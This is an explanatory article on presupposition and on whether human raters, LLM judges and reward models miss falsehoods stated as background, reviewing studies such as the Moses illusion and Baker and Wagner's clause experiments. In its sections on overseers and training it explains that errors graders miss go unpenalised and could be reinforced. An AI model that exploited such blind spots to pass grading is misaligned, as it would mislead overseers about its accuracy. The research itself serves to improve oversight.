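# Do overseers of AI answers miss falsehoods stated as background?

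## Presupposed content, and who grades AI answers

Companies that build AI chatbots ask people, and increasingly other AI models, to grade the chatbots' answers. They use the grades to train the next version of a system, choose between versions and decide whether one is fit for release. Much of this grading concerns accuracy. A factual error can be in a sentence's main claim or in something the sentence presents as already settled, where a grader focused on the main claim might miss it. Linguists and philosophers call this background content presupposition, and they have tests for identifying it. They didn't develop the tests for AI, but any study of whether graders miss such errors has to start with them.

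Suppose a user asks a chatbot why fires burned for days after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, and the chatbot answers: "The late-afternoon earthquake broke the water mains." The explanation is sound. The fires burned for several days, according to History.com's *1906 San Francisco Earthquake*. *Historic Earthquakes*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), describes broken mains, a broken pipeline that had carried water from San Andreas Lake to the city, and fires that raged for lack of water. Only the time of day is wrong. The USGS's *5:12 AM* puts a widely felt foreshock at almost exactly 5:12 in the morning, local time, and the main shock 20 to 25 seconds later.

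A writer could put the false time in a sentence of its own, in a "which" clause, or in the phrase that names the earthquake. Each row of the table shows one of these versions, its negation, and its question form.

| Placement of the false time | Statement | Negation | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The earthquake struck in the late afternoon. (It broke the water mains.) | The earthquake did not strike in the late afternoon. | Did the earthquake strike in the late afternoon? |
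| In a "which" clause | The earthquake, which struck in the late afternoon, broke the water mains. | The earthquake, which struck in the late afternoon, did not break the water mains. | Did the earthquake, which struck in the late afternoon, break the water mains? |
| Presupposed | The late-afternoon earthquake broke the water mains. | The late-afternoon earthquake did not break the water mains. | Did the late-afternoon earthquake break the water mains? |

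In the top row, neither the negation nor the question preserves the false time. The negation denies it, and is therefore true, while the question leaves it open. In the other rows, the negation and the question apply only to what is said about the water mains, so both still convey that the time was late afternoon. The top row asserts the time, presenting it as the main point for the reader to accept or deny. In the lower rows, the time is backgrounded content, an umbrella term for whatever lies outside a sentence's main point.

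### What a presupposition is

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), speakers presuppose something when their wording marks it as taken for granted rather than as part of the main content. Words and constructions that do this are called triggers. "The" is a trigger, so "the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago" presupposes that the country has a prime minister. "Know" and "realise" presuppose that the clause after them is true, "stop" and "continue" presuppose that something was already going on, and "it was X who did it" presupposes that somebody did it. A clause that opens with "after" or "before" usually presupposes that the event in it took place. Words such as "again" and "too" are also triggers.

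When a presupposition survives after a sentence is negated or turned into a question, linguists call this projection. The encyclopedia recommends trying several such tests, because some inferences pass one and fail another. For example, "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that they haven't.

A speaker can cancel a presupposition only when its trigger sits under a negation or something similar. For example, "The late-afternoon earthquake didn't break the mains, because there was no late-afternoon earthquake" makes sense, but "The late-afternoon earthquake broke the mains, but there was no late-afternoon earthquake" is a contradiction. A writer who uses "the late-afternoon earthquake" in an ordinary positive sentence is therefore as committed to the false time as one who states it outright, and a grader checking for accuracy has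 no reason to treat the error more leniently.

It is not obvious what mark the sentence deserves. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" is false, because it claims, falsely, that such a king exists. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that a sentence of this kind is neither true nor false. On his view, one sentence presupposes another if the second has to be true for the first to have a truth value. So the earthquake answer is false on Russell's view and has no truth value on Strawson's. Neither verdict quite fits the experience of reading it, since the reader knows which earthquake the answer is about and learns, correctly, why the fires spread. Stephen Yablo, in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, separates catastrophic cases, where a false presupposition leaves nothing said, from those where it merely makes the remark ill-advised, irrelevant or false. The earthquake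 answer is not catastrophic in this sense, which makes it awkward to grade. The error would be hard to miss if it left the answer saying nothing, but the answer still informs the reader.

AI systems do produce doubtful content in this form. In *Politicians vs ChatGPT*, Garassino, Masia and colleagues (2024) compared two campaign speeches each by Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and Nicola Zingaretti with two that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the persona of each. On average, the generated speeches contained more questionable presuppositions than the real ones, many of them carried by change-of-state verbs in slogans such as "we must build our future". This is weak evidence about factual answers, because the model is old, the researchers prompted it to be persuasive, and they counted contestable opinions as well as falsehoods as questionable.

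### Common ground and accommodation

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker shifted the study of presupposition from sentences to speakers. On his account, a presupposition is something a speaker would normally expect to find in the common ground, the information that people in a conversation take each other to share. Stalnaker (1973) also describes cases in which a speaker only pretends to assume that something is common knowledge, and everyone can see through the pretence.

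*Pragmatic Accommodation* (2021), a handbook chapter, gives an everyday example. A colleague at a big-city university, where many of the staff own no car, arrives late and says, "I'm awfully sorry, my car wouldn't start this morning." Nobody had assumed she owned a car, but the listener would normally add this to what he knows about her and carry on with the conversation. Accepting a presupposition that was not previously shared is called accommodation. The user who asked about the fires is in much the same position. If he doesn't know when the earthquake struck, the phrase "the late-afternoon earthquake" will give him a false time as if he already knew it.

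David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, turned this into a rule. If someone says something that requires a presupposition P, and P was not in place just before, then P comes into existence at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits. He contrasted conversation with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and walking does not change the count to four. In conversation, the score tends to adjust so that whatever was said counts as correct play, as long as nobody objects. A listener who says "But France has three kings!" stops the adjustment.

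Listeners also don't accept everything that is presented as background. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) point out in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* that a listener who knows nothing about the speaker's pets will more readily accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" than the same sentence about a penguin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, new information can pass as given only if it is neither contentious nor otherwise remarkable. It also notes that some presupposition triggers don't easily introduce new information. For example, a listener who hears "Wilma is pregnant, too" out of the blue will wonder who else is. If an answer falsely places an earthquake in the late afternoon, the detail is unremarkable, and nothing in the phrase prompts the reader to look for an earlier mention.

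Lewis's rule governs what the parties to a conversation take for granted or purport to take for granted, perhaps only for the sake of argument. A grader can therefore grant a presupposition while disbelieving it, so the rule does not require graders to let false background details pass. A grader could go along with the late afternoon while following the explanation and then mark that detail wrong. The theory bears directly on placement because it describes how presupposed wording affects a conversation. However, it rests on judgements about example sentences and does not measure how often graders fail to object.

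### Why a "which" clause is something else

The "which" clause passes both tests in the table, but many linguists do not count it as a presupposition in the strict sense, mainly because such clauses usually introduce new information. Potts (2005), in *A preliminary case for conventional implicatures*, quotes a newspaper sentence about Sweden exporting synthetic wolf urine, with an aside explaining that people spray it along roads to keep elk away. Readers were not expected to know this already. He adds that asides sound wrong when they repeat information that is already shared. After "Lance Armstrong survived cancer", it is odd to continue with "Lance, a cancer survivor," but natural to say that most riders know he is a cancer survivor, because what follows "know" can be old information. Syrett and Koev (2018) make the same distinction, but allow that presuppositions can sometimes be informative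 too.

Potts has a second argument, based on truth values. In "Lance Armstrong, an Arkansan, has won the 2003 Tour de France", the aside is false because Armstrong is a Texan, but the main claim was true when Potts wrote (Armstrong has since lost the title). A reader can accept the main claim without accepting the aside. Potts therefore gives the sentence two separate truth values, whereas a standard theory of presupposition would make the main claim depend on the background. Likewise, the earthquake sentence with its "which" clause is true about the mains but false about the hour.

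Potts uses "backgrounded" only for information the parties already share, so for him these clauses are not backgrounded. They are backgrounded in the broader sense of lying outside the main point, except that a clause at the end of a sentence can behave like an ordinary assertion. Koev, in *On the Grounding Status of Appositive Relative Clauses*, tests this by asking whether a listener can answer the clause directly with "No" or "That's not true". If someone says "Edna, who is a fearless leader, started the descent", the reply "No, she isn't" sounds wrong, because "no" is heard as denying that she started the descent. The same reply works for "Jack invited Edna, who is a fearless leader". Likewise, the false time is much easier to challenge in "The water mains broke in the earthquake, which struck in the late afternoon" than in the version in the table. An experiment that compares main clauses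 with subordinate ones can mislead if it ignores where the subordinate clause falls.

The bottom row of the table needs a qualification. Only one earthquake is under discussion, so "late-afternoon" adds a fact about it rather than helping the reader identify it. Linguists disagree about how to classify such adjectives. Chang (2022), in *Another take on nonrestrictive adjectives*, gives the example of an owner whose dogs are all ill and who talks of taking "my sick dogs" to the vet. Chang finds that these adjectives project much as presuppositions do, without requiring the information to be shared beforehand, and that they fit neither established category. A stricter example of presupposed content is "The earthquake that struck in the late afternoon broke the water mains." Koev counts a relative clause inside a definite phrase of this kind as presupposed, and the sentence differs from the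 middle row by one word and a pair of commas.

### Premises that come from the user

In the example so far, the question is sound and the answer introduces the falsehood. The question can also contain the falsehood. If a user asks why the late-afternoon earthquake of 1906 led to such long fires, a chatbot may reply, "Because it broke the water mains." The reply states nothing false, but it goes along with the false premise that the earthquake struck in the late afternoon. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, collected real questions of this type from a Reddit forum, including "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", which wrongly assumes that power plants store current. The best response to such a question corrects the premise.

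The linguistic mechanism is the same whether a false premise comes from the user's question or the chatbot's answer. The chatbot has to object to a false premise in the question, and a grader then judges whether it did, but the grader is the first who could object to one that the answer introduces. Results on how models respond to misleading questions may not carry over to models that grade, because a model may go along with a user for reasons, such as a habit of agreeing, that affect it less when it assesses someone else's text.

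### The overseers

An overseer is a person or model whose verdict on an AI answer helps to train, select or approve a system. Human raters, the most familiar kind, check answers against written guidelines, sometimes with a search engine or specialist training and often under time pressure. An LLM judge is a language model that a developer has prompted to grade or compare answers, with or without a reference answer known to be correct. A reward model is trained on many earlier verdicts to score any answer with a single number. In the usual set-up, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward model's score, and training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded preferences. A reward model of this kind gives no reasons, so a lower score would be the only sign that it had detected the false time.

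Overseers either score one answer by itself or choose between two, and the format could affect whether they notice background errors. If one answer mentions a late-afternoon earthquake and the other an early-morning one, the contradiction may prompt the overseer to check the time, though it does not show which answer is right. If only one answer mentions the time, the overseer has no contradiction to notice.

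The verdicts then feed into training. In reinforcement learning, the system produces answers, the overseer or a reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also train directly on pairs in which an overseer has marked the better answer, or train only on the best of several answers. None of these methods discourages an error that doesn't lower the verdict. Training could even make such errors more common if a specific detail, like the time of day, makes an answer look better informed. And when a developer relies on the same overseer to decide whether a system is accurate enough to release, the missed errors make the system look more accurate than it is.

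### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

An overseer who passes the late-afternoon earthquake may not know when it struck, in which case the remedy is more information, such as a reference answer, a source document or a better-informed rater. Or the overseer may know that it struck around dawn but fail to use that knowledge, as people do when they answer a question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, despite knowing it was Noah. More information would not help then, but directing attention to the detail might. One way to do this is claim extraction, which breaks an answer into short self-contained statements and so would move the false time from the bottom row of the table to the top.

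An experimenter can tell the two failures apart by asking the overseer, separately from the grading, what time the earthquake struck. Placement should matter mainly when the overseer knows the time but doesn't use that knowledge, since an overseer who doesn't know it and can't look it up will miss the error in every row. An overseer with a search engine may look up a time that the answer asserts but not think to look up one that it mentions in passing, so placement can also affect whether she learns the right time at all. To attribute a miss to placement alone, the experimenter needs an overseer who gives the right time when asked, catches the false one when the answer asserts it, and misses it when the answer presupposes it.

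## The Moses and survivors questions: errors readers know but miss

Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" About half the time, people answered "two", although they knew that Noah took the animals. This error is a semantic illusion. Büttner (2002) writes in *Moses and the Ark* that a reader has a semantic illusion when she interprets a sentence as if it contained the right word, although it contains a similar but wrong one, and there is evidence that she knows the right one.

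The definition doesn't require comparing a falsehood when it is asserted with the same falsehood when it is presupposed, and some of the best-known results on the illusion don't include that comparison.

### The task and the knowledge check

Erickson and Mattson showed their questions on a computer, one at a time for five seconds each, and warned participants that some might be unanswerable. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, modelled their instructions on this warning. Their example was "Why was President Gerald Ford forced to resign his office?" Ford was not forced to resign, so the correct reply was "can't say". Participants were to write "don't know" only if they lacked the answer. People in these experiments have therefore been warned that a question may contain a false premise. In a separate knowledge check, they are asked, for instance,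 which biblical figure took the animals on the ark.

Participants who had the relevant knowledge still answered Erickson and Mattson's four distorted questions as if they contained no error 52% of the time. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that this illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon instead of Moses. Both versions presuppose their falsehood in the same way, so readers can catch a false presupposition if the wrong name is different enough from the right one.

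In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson asked people whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true or false, and the illusion rate fell to 27%. The drop could reflect placement, since the question presupposes that Moses took the animals and the statement asserts it. It could also reflect the change of task, because someone judging whether a sentence is true is already assessing it, while someone answering the question is looking for a number. Erickson and Mattson concluded that focus, the emphasis a sentence gives to one of its parts, was not the underlying cause of the illusion. Büttner later tested the same content in both forms, expecting the different demands of the tasks to matter, and also found more illusions with questions. Grading an answer is closer to the true-or-false task, so 27% is probably the better guide to what an overseer would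 miss, though only for sentences like these. Researchers build them around one familiar fact and one carefully chosen wrong word, and when Büttner had people rate them, they differed from ordinary sentences in several respects.

Reder and Kusbit (1991) found evidence against the idea that people notice the error in the Moses question and answer anyway, out of politeness or because they can tell what the questioner meant. They told participants either to take the questions literally and reply "can't say" to distorted ones, or to ignore small errors and answer the question that was evidently intended. If people normally notice the error and then overlook it, the second instruction should be harder, because it adds a step. Instead, participants answered faster and made fewer mistakes under that instruction.

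Speckmann and Unkelbach let participants object to a question by offering the option "This question can't be answered in this form" with each of 40 multiple-choice questions. The 200 online participants in this experiment still chose the illusory answer for 53% of the distorted questions. The figure was 52% when the researchers counted only the facts that participants could later supply without prompting. So most of these readers probably failed to notice the errors, rather than ignoring them out of politeness.

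### Moving the wrong name into focus

Brédart and Modolo (1988) came much closer to a test of placement. Working in French, they gave people single statements on paper to judge true or false, and moved the wrong name in and out of an "it was X who" construction:

- It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark.
- It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark.

Linguists call such sentences clefts. The first asserts that Moses took the animals, and the second presupposes it. In Büttner's results table, people accepted 9% of the false statements when the wrong name was in the "it was" slot and 34% when another word was there. Both conditions used the same falsehood and task, and the design included a knowledge check, so this is direct evidence that a falsehood's placement affects whether people accept it.

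The French result leaves open whether readers miss more errors in the background or notice more in the "it was" slot than they would in a plain sentence. A plain sentence is the natural baseline because a cleft emphasizes the name as well as asserting it, and most errors asserted in an AI answer get no such emphasis. The 27% figure for Erickson and Mattson's plain statements falls between the two French figures, as it would if both effects were present, but the languages and sentences differ too much for the comparison to be good evidence.

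*Enhancement and suppression effects resulting from information structuring in sentences* (Sanford, Price and Sanford, 2009) compared emphatic sentences with plain ones, but measured reading speed instead of error detection. Its 42 participants read either "It was John who lost his daughter", which emphasizes John, or "John lost his daughter", followed by a sentence about one of the two people. After the emphatic version, they read a follow-up about the father 256 milliseconds faster than after the plain one, and a follow-up about the daughter 261 milliseconds slower. If error detection works the same way, stressing a correct detail makes a false one elsewhere in the sentence harder to catch than it would be in a plain sentence.

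Experiments with altered texts also suggest that readers process backgrounded words more coarsely. Sturt, Sanford and two co-authors (2004) had people read a short passage twice and report any change. Sometimes one word was different the second time, and readers noticed more changes to words in focus than to words outside it. The researchers proposed that readers store a word in finer detail when it is in focus. On this account, someone who has stored "hat" only as something worn on the head will not notice that it has become "cap", because both fit what she remembers. Sanford and colleagues found similar effects of focus on memory when people heard the passages instead of reading them. The altered-text task tests memory for wording, not knowledge of the world, so it doesn't measure how many falsehoods readers would miss.

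Word order seems to matter less. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) put the wrong word near the front or end of Dutch statements, and Büttner lists illusion rates of 25% and 24% for closely related words. Brédart and Modolo's result is therefore less likely to have come merely from moving Moses to the start of the sentence.

Readers miss background errors much more often when the errors resemble the truth. Raposo and Marques (2013), in *The contribution of fronto-parietal regions to sentence comprehension*, scanned the brains of 17 Portuguese speakers while they judged cleft sentences in which any false word was in the background part. Some errors were close to the truth, as in "It was the terrible stepmother who tried to kill Cinderella with a poisoned apple" (it was Snow White). Others were remote, such as placing Bambi's mother on a beach when the hunters killed her. Participants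 judged 77% of the sentences with remote errors correctly but only 38% of those with close ones. They missed 60% of the close errors even on facts that they got right in a questionnaire afterwards. The study had no version with the error in focus, so it can't show how much of that 60% is due to placement. A late-afternoon earthquake in an account of the San Francisco fires is probably a close error, since nothing else in the account has to change to fit it.

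### Where should the survivors be buried?

Barton and Sanford (1993) asked participants to read about a plane crash and then answer a question about where to bury the survivors. Everyone knows that survivors are alive and shouldn't be buried, so ignorance can't explain a failure to object. Barton and Sanford varied the words used for the survivors and recorded the detection rate, the share of participants who spotted the problem.

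| Whom the question proposes to bury | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| The survivors | 60% |
| The injured, wounded or maimed | 17.5% |
| The surviving injured, wounded or maimed | 66% |
| The surviving dead (a separate experiment) | 23% |

Injured people are as unsuitable for burial as survivors, yet far fewer participants objected to burying them. According to Büttner's summary, this is because "injured" only presupposes that a person is alive. Calling someone a survivor asserts that he lived, while calling him injured asserts that he was harmed and takes for granted that he is alive. This fits the usual tests for presupposition, since "He wasn't injured" and "Was he injured?" both normally suggest a living person. A reader who takes "injured" to mean only that someone was harmed in a crash finds nothing that conflicts with a burial. Detection rose to 66% when the word "surviving" was added,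 which gives no new information about the injured but states explicitly that they are alive.

The phrase "the surviving dead" contradicts itself, but only 23% of readers objected. The word "dead" fits burial so well that readers apparently didn't examine the phrase further, even with "surviving" right beside it. Readers can therefore miss an error even when the information that reveals it is stated openly.

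*Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) gives a similar example: "Can a man marry his widow's sister?" Nearly 90% of people said yes. "Widow" describes a woman and conveys her husband's death only as background, so readers pictured a wedding and missed that the man was dead.

These puzzles differ from the earthquake answer because their background information is true. The word "injured" implies that the people are alive, which would expose the error, while the false idea that they need burying is in the question throughout. The experiment therefore bears on where the evidence against a falsehood is placed, not where the falsehood itself is placed. An overseer could face both problems in one answer, with the error in one subordinate phrase and the detail that contradicts it in another.

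The story around the question also had a large effect on detection. In a third experiment, Barton and Sanford hid the survivors question in a short questionnaire about social issues and described the accident as either a plane crash or a bicycle crash. Depending on the wording, detection ranged from 26% to 46% for the plane and from 73% to 93% for the bicycle. Because plane crashes kill people, readers expect burials and accept the mention of one more easily, whereas a bicycle crash gives them little reason to think of burials. Using an active sentence also raised detection for the plane crash, from around 30% to around 45%.

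Extra detail lowered detection when it was relevant to the question. In the fourth experiment, 76% of participants caught the error in the basic version or with irrelevant information added, but only 49% did when the scenario included information relevant to choosing a burial place. When the wording drew attention to the anomaly, all of them caught it. The falsehood was the same in each version, but the versions differed in how much they gave readers to think about besides whether the survivors were dead. A long and helpful AI answer could distract a grader similarly, though the participants in these experiments weren't grading answers.

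### A partial match with what the reader knows

To notice the error in the Moses question, a reader has to take in the name "Moses", recall the fact about Noah, and compare the two. Reder and Kusbit (1991) asked which of these steps fails when readers miss the error.

Perhaps readers miss the error because they skip the name "Moses" or misread it as "Noah". Reder and Kusbit tested this by showing questions one word at a time and timing how long participants took to press a key for the next word. People still gave the illusory answer to 32% of the distorted questions, about the same rate as when they saw whole questions.

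Another possible explanation is that the fact about Noah comes to mind too slowly or too faintly. If so, practice should help, so Reder and Kusbit had participants study or memorise the relevant facts before the test. Studying raised correct answers on the literal task from 56% to 69% in one experiment and from 36% to 59% in another, and it made answers faster. But across the two experiments the illusion rate was 31% for studied facts and 35% for unstudied ones, and Reder and Kusbit found no specific benefit for catching distortions. Participants who had studied the right fact still sometimes failed to use it to reject the wrong name.

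The remaining explanation is that the error occurs when the reader compares the question with the stored fact. On Reder and Kusbit's account, this comparison is only partial, and the reader accepts the question if enough of it fits. "Animals", "of each kind" and "the Ark" all fit the story of Noah. Moses fits fairly well too, as another Old Testament figure who received commands from God, some of them involving water. The reader therefore accepts the match and retrieves the answer, "two", from memory. Song and Schwarz describe a two-stage version in which a quick first pass flags possible mismatches and the reader carefully inspects only the flagged words. The first pass flags Nixon but not Moses, so the reader never inspects Moses carefully.

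This explains why studying the facts didn't help. Studying brings the story of Noah to mind sooner but doesn't make readers check the question against it more strictly. A grader with a reference answer could make the same error. She could read the right time in the reference and the wrong time in the answer, and still accept the answer because both describe the San Francisco earthquake.

Several other results in Büttner's table fit the account:

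- Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) got illusions on 29% of Dutch statements when the wrong name was closely related to the right one, against 16% when it was less related.
- Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) first taught participants to associate the wrong name with something else in the sentence. Illusions went from 17% to 32% for less related names, and from 30% to 44% for closely related ones.
- Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) put another question first. When it brought out a difference between the right and the wrong term, participants detected 59% of the distortions, against 47% after an irrelevant question. A question about what the two had in common made no difference, at 48%.

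In the last result, rehearsing the correct fact did little, but reminding readers how the two people differ made the mismatch easier to see.

Readers may miss a wrong name because it sounds like the right one, even if the two are not close in meaning. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* introduced a question about the famous line that Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon, and reports that people usually treat such questions as valid despite knowing that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. The researchers attribute this to how similar his name sounds to Neil Armstrong's. Büttner objects that "Armstrong" alone is a perfect match for the moon landing, so the shared surname may mislead readers regardless of sound. On either explanation, a grader could accept an answer that names the wrong person because the surname is right.

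Partial matching is a theory of errors in general, whether or not the falsehood is in the background, but it fits the results on focus. If readers compare a focused word more closely with what they know, they are less likely to miss that Moses has replaced Noah when the name follows "it was". The theory also helps explain shallow processing, in which readers build a good-enough meaning without checking every word against what they know. People constantly make sense of slips and loose wording, and a reader who stopped at each imperfect match would understand very little.

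### Errors that slow readers down without being reported

Readers may register an error even when they don't report it. In *Shallow semantic processing of text*, Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007) tracked people's eyes as they read sentences such as one about Amanda, who was bouncing all over because she had taken too many "tranquillizing sedatives". Readers often failed to report the anomaly, but their eye movements gave evidence that they had detected it while reading. In other recordings, people judging statements true or false slowed down shortly after errors, including those they missed. Raposo and Marques found a similar pattern in response times. People took about 3.2 seconds over sentences with close errors and 2.9 seconds over true ones, with no significant difference between the errors they caught and those they missed.

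Bohan, who ran four eye-tracking studies and one that recorded electrical activity in the brain, is more cautious. Anomalies that readers noticed severely disrupted their reading, after a slight delay. There was some sign that readers unconsciously processed the anomalies they missed, but the effects were weak and Bohan calls for replication. He also found that people detected fewer anomalies when they had more to process at once.

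If readers do slow down at errors they miss, they must be comparing the text with memory more fully than their answers suggest, and the mismatch may simply be too faint to prompt a second look. The slowing makes no difference to a grade if an overseer hesitates for a quarter of a second over the late-afternoon earthquake and then passes it anyway. None of these recordings compares an error stated as background with the same error asserted directly, so we can't tell from them whether putting an error in the background weakens the mismatch signal or only the reader's response to it.

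### Fonts, typos and money

Several researchers have tried to make readers more careful without telling them where to look. Song and Schwarz did this by changing the typeface, giving 32 students the Moses question in either plain black Arial or a grey script that was harder to read. Among those who saw Arial, 88% answered "two", compared with 53% of those who saw the script. With 60 more students and a question about the whale that named Joshua instead of Jonah, the figures were 47% and 23%. Song and Schwarz argued that easy-to-read text feels familiar, and that people trust their first thought about familiar things.

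The harder font also made the first group worse at naming the country famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. Correct answers fell from 88% to 53%. The students had become less willing to trust their first thought even when it was right.

Attempts to repeat the font effect have had mixed results. Janoušková, Kocyan and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of font readability on the Moses illusion*, tested 87 students and found no significant difference, with 43% detecting the error in the hard font and 37% in the easy one. Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, a class project with 52 online participants, did find the effect, with 92% missing the error in the easy font and 69% in the hard one. If one more person in the hard-font group had answered "two", the result would not have been significant by the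 usual threshold. The evidence is weaker for related claims that hard fonts improve reasoning. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) pooled an original experiment with 16 replication attempts and found no effect on solution rates. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a large multi-site study in which a hard font did not improve performance on logic problems. This evidence doesn't support relying on a hard-to-read font to make graders more accurate.

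In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser (2025) report three studies in which they introduced a typo or left out a word in sentences that already contained a semantic error. Their results suggest that the typo or missing word distracted people from the semantic error. They found no clear evidence that noticing a slip in the wording led to deeper reading, and suggest that shallow processing may be the default. A grader who has just found a misspelling in an AI answer may therefore be no more likely to find the wrong date next to it. The studies tested competing errors, not the effect of an error's placement.

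Financial incentives reduced these errors only slightly. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran two experiments with 613 participants on a German university campus, each answering 20 distorted and 20 sound questions. Some received only a flat fee. Others also gained or lost 15 or 30 cents per answer, for up to €12 extra, and could skip questions without penalty. On average, participants answered 8.9 of the 20 distorted questions as if they were sound when they had no incentives, and 7.8 with the highest incentives. The reduction was significant in only one of the experiments, but also in the combined data.

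Incentives hardly improved the participants' ability to find errors, however. They correctly rejected 44% of the distorted questions without incentives and 46% with the highest ones. Their false alarm rate, the share of sound questions they wrongly rejected, stayed at 11%. The prospect of losing money did make them skip more questions.

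## False facts in main and subordinate clauses: the Baker and Wagner experiments

Most of the Moses experiments asked people to answer questions and merely warned them that some might be faulty. Graders have a different job, since finding errors is part of what they are there to do. Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, gave students that job and varied where in a sentence the error appeared. One of their false facts linked hieroglyphics with Russia instead of Egypt. Different students read different versions of the sentence:

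- With the false fact in a "which" clause: "Hieroglyphics, which is usually associated with the Russians, is a kind of picture writing."
- With the false fact in the main clause: "Hieroglyphics, which is a kind of picture writing, is usually associated with the Russians."

Both sentences contain the same true claim and the same false one, and they differ only in which claim is in the main clause. This is direct evidence on the effect of placement, and of all the laboratory studies it comes closest to grading.

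Erickson and Mattson had ruled out focus as the cause of the Moses illusion because the illusion persisted when people judged statements instead of answering questions. Baker and Wagner objected that statements also present some information as background. Readers tend to treat what comes early in a sentence as already known and what comes late as new, so they may have checked the number of animals but not the name Moses. Baker had also found in 1985 that many students missed a phrase that called Ronald Reagan a former governor of Montana.

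### Judging single sentences by ear

The first experiment used facts that nearly every student knew. Baker and Wagner wrote pairs of statements on the same topic and changed one word in one of them to make it false, for example by calling whales the largest amphibians on earth. They had 28 students rate how sure they were that each statement was true or false, and kept the 36 pairs that the students rated correctly with the most confidence. They then turned each pair into two sentences like those about hieroglyphics.

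Another 32 students listened to 64 recorded sentences, with ten seconds between them, and called each one true or false. They were to answer "false" if any part of a sentence was wrong. When the false fact was in the main clause, they rejected 16.00 of 18 sentences on average, or 89%. When it was in the subordinate clause, they rejected 14.59, or 81%. The difference was statistically reliable across students and across sentences.

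The main clause always ended the sentence, so students might just have remembered the ending better. Baker and Wagner thought this unlikely because hearing a sentence and answering rarely took more than seven seconds in total, and a separate group easily repeated every sentence word for word. But people can remember a whole sentence and still check its last few words most carefully. Students also judged each sentence as a whole, so they could get credit for answering "false" even if they had rejected the clause that was true.

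### Underlining false facts in paragraphs

The second experiment dealt with both problems. Each of 63 students read 20 paragraphs averaging about 95 words, underlined anything false and explained why it was false. They worked at their own pace and could reread. Fourteen paragraphs had one false fact in a test sentence. Of the other six, three had two false facts each and three had none, so that students couldn't count on finding exactly one.

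For 33 of the students, the test sentences again had a "which" clause followed by the rest of the main clause. The other 30 read compound sentences, which joined the same two claims with "and" so that neither was subordinate: "Hieroglyphics is usually associated with the Russians and is a kind of picture writing." In both groups, the false claim came first in half of the test sentences and second in the rest.

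Afterwards, the students answered multiple-choice questions about the facts, including who used hieroglyphics. Baker and Wagner used the answers to exclude misses due to ignorance. For example, a student who underlined five of seven false facts, and knew the truth about only one of the two she missed, scored five out of six. The table gives the detection rates after this correction.

| Sentence form | False claim first | False claim second |
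|---|---|---|
| "Which" clause, then main clause | 69% | 80% |
| Two claims joined by "and" | 78% | 79% |

In the compound sentences, students caught almost the same share of early and late errors. If they had simply checked the ends of sentences more carefully, they would have missed more of the early ones. An early error was harder to catch only when it was in a subordinate clause. The statistical support for this contrast is modest, since the p-value was only a little under the usual threshold of .05.

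The compound sentences also help answer a question that Brédart and Modolo's French experiment left open: whether readers miss more errors in the background or notice more in an emphasized position. Students noticed errors in the main clause no more often than in either half of a compound sentence, and they noticed errors in the "which" clause less often than in any of those three positions. So the background position seems to have lowered detection, while the main clause gave no advantage. However, this comparison is between two groups of students, and Baker and Wagner did not test it separately.

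Students might have skipped the "which" clauses as unimportant. To check this, Baker and Wagner also asked them to choose the answer the paragraph had given to each multiple-choice question, whether or not it was true. Students identified the paragraph's answer 92% of the time when the false fact was in a "which" clause and 89% of the time when it was in a main clause. Even if they did so for every error they had caught, they must also have done so for about three-quarters of the errors they had missed. They had therefore noticed the word "Russians" and not misread it as "Egyptians".

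That test was easy. A student who knew that the Egyptians used hieroglyphics, and remembered that the paragraphs contained false facts, only had to guess between the other two options. Baker and Wagner accept that a harder memory test might have found a difference between the clauses. They claim only that readers processed the subordinate clauses to some extent and still failed to recognise the falsehoods in them.

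### The size of the effect

Moving an error into a "which" clause raised the share of misses from 11% to 19% in the first experiment and from 20% to 31% in the second. If a reader of the second experiment's paragraphs knew enough to catch 100 errors, she would miss about 31 if they were all in "which" clauses, and about 20 even if they were all in main clauses. Placement makes a noticeable difference, but it doesn't account for most of the errors she misses in the background.

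Baker and Wagner expected the effect to be larger in ordinary reading, where nobody has told the reader to look for falsehoods, but they did not test this. An overseer grading for accuracy is more like the students in their experiments than like an ordinary reader, though she may also have to judge whether the answer is helpful, complete and well written.

The errors were fairly blatant. In one sentence doctors used rats to let blood, and in another the Emerald City was named after a red stone. Baker and Wagner point out that they did not vary how closely the false fact resembled the true one. That resemblance made a large difference in the Moses experiments and in Raposo and Marques's study. More readers would probably miss a wrong hour in an account of an earthquake than a red emerald, whether it appeared in a main or a subordinate clause.

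The students also knew the facts well and met errors often, since 17 of the 20 paragraphs contained at least one. A grader of AI answers may know the subject only partly and read many correct answers between errors. Baker and Wagner don't report a false alarm rate, so it is unclear how much of the students' success came from underlining a lot of text, whether or not it was false.

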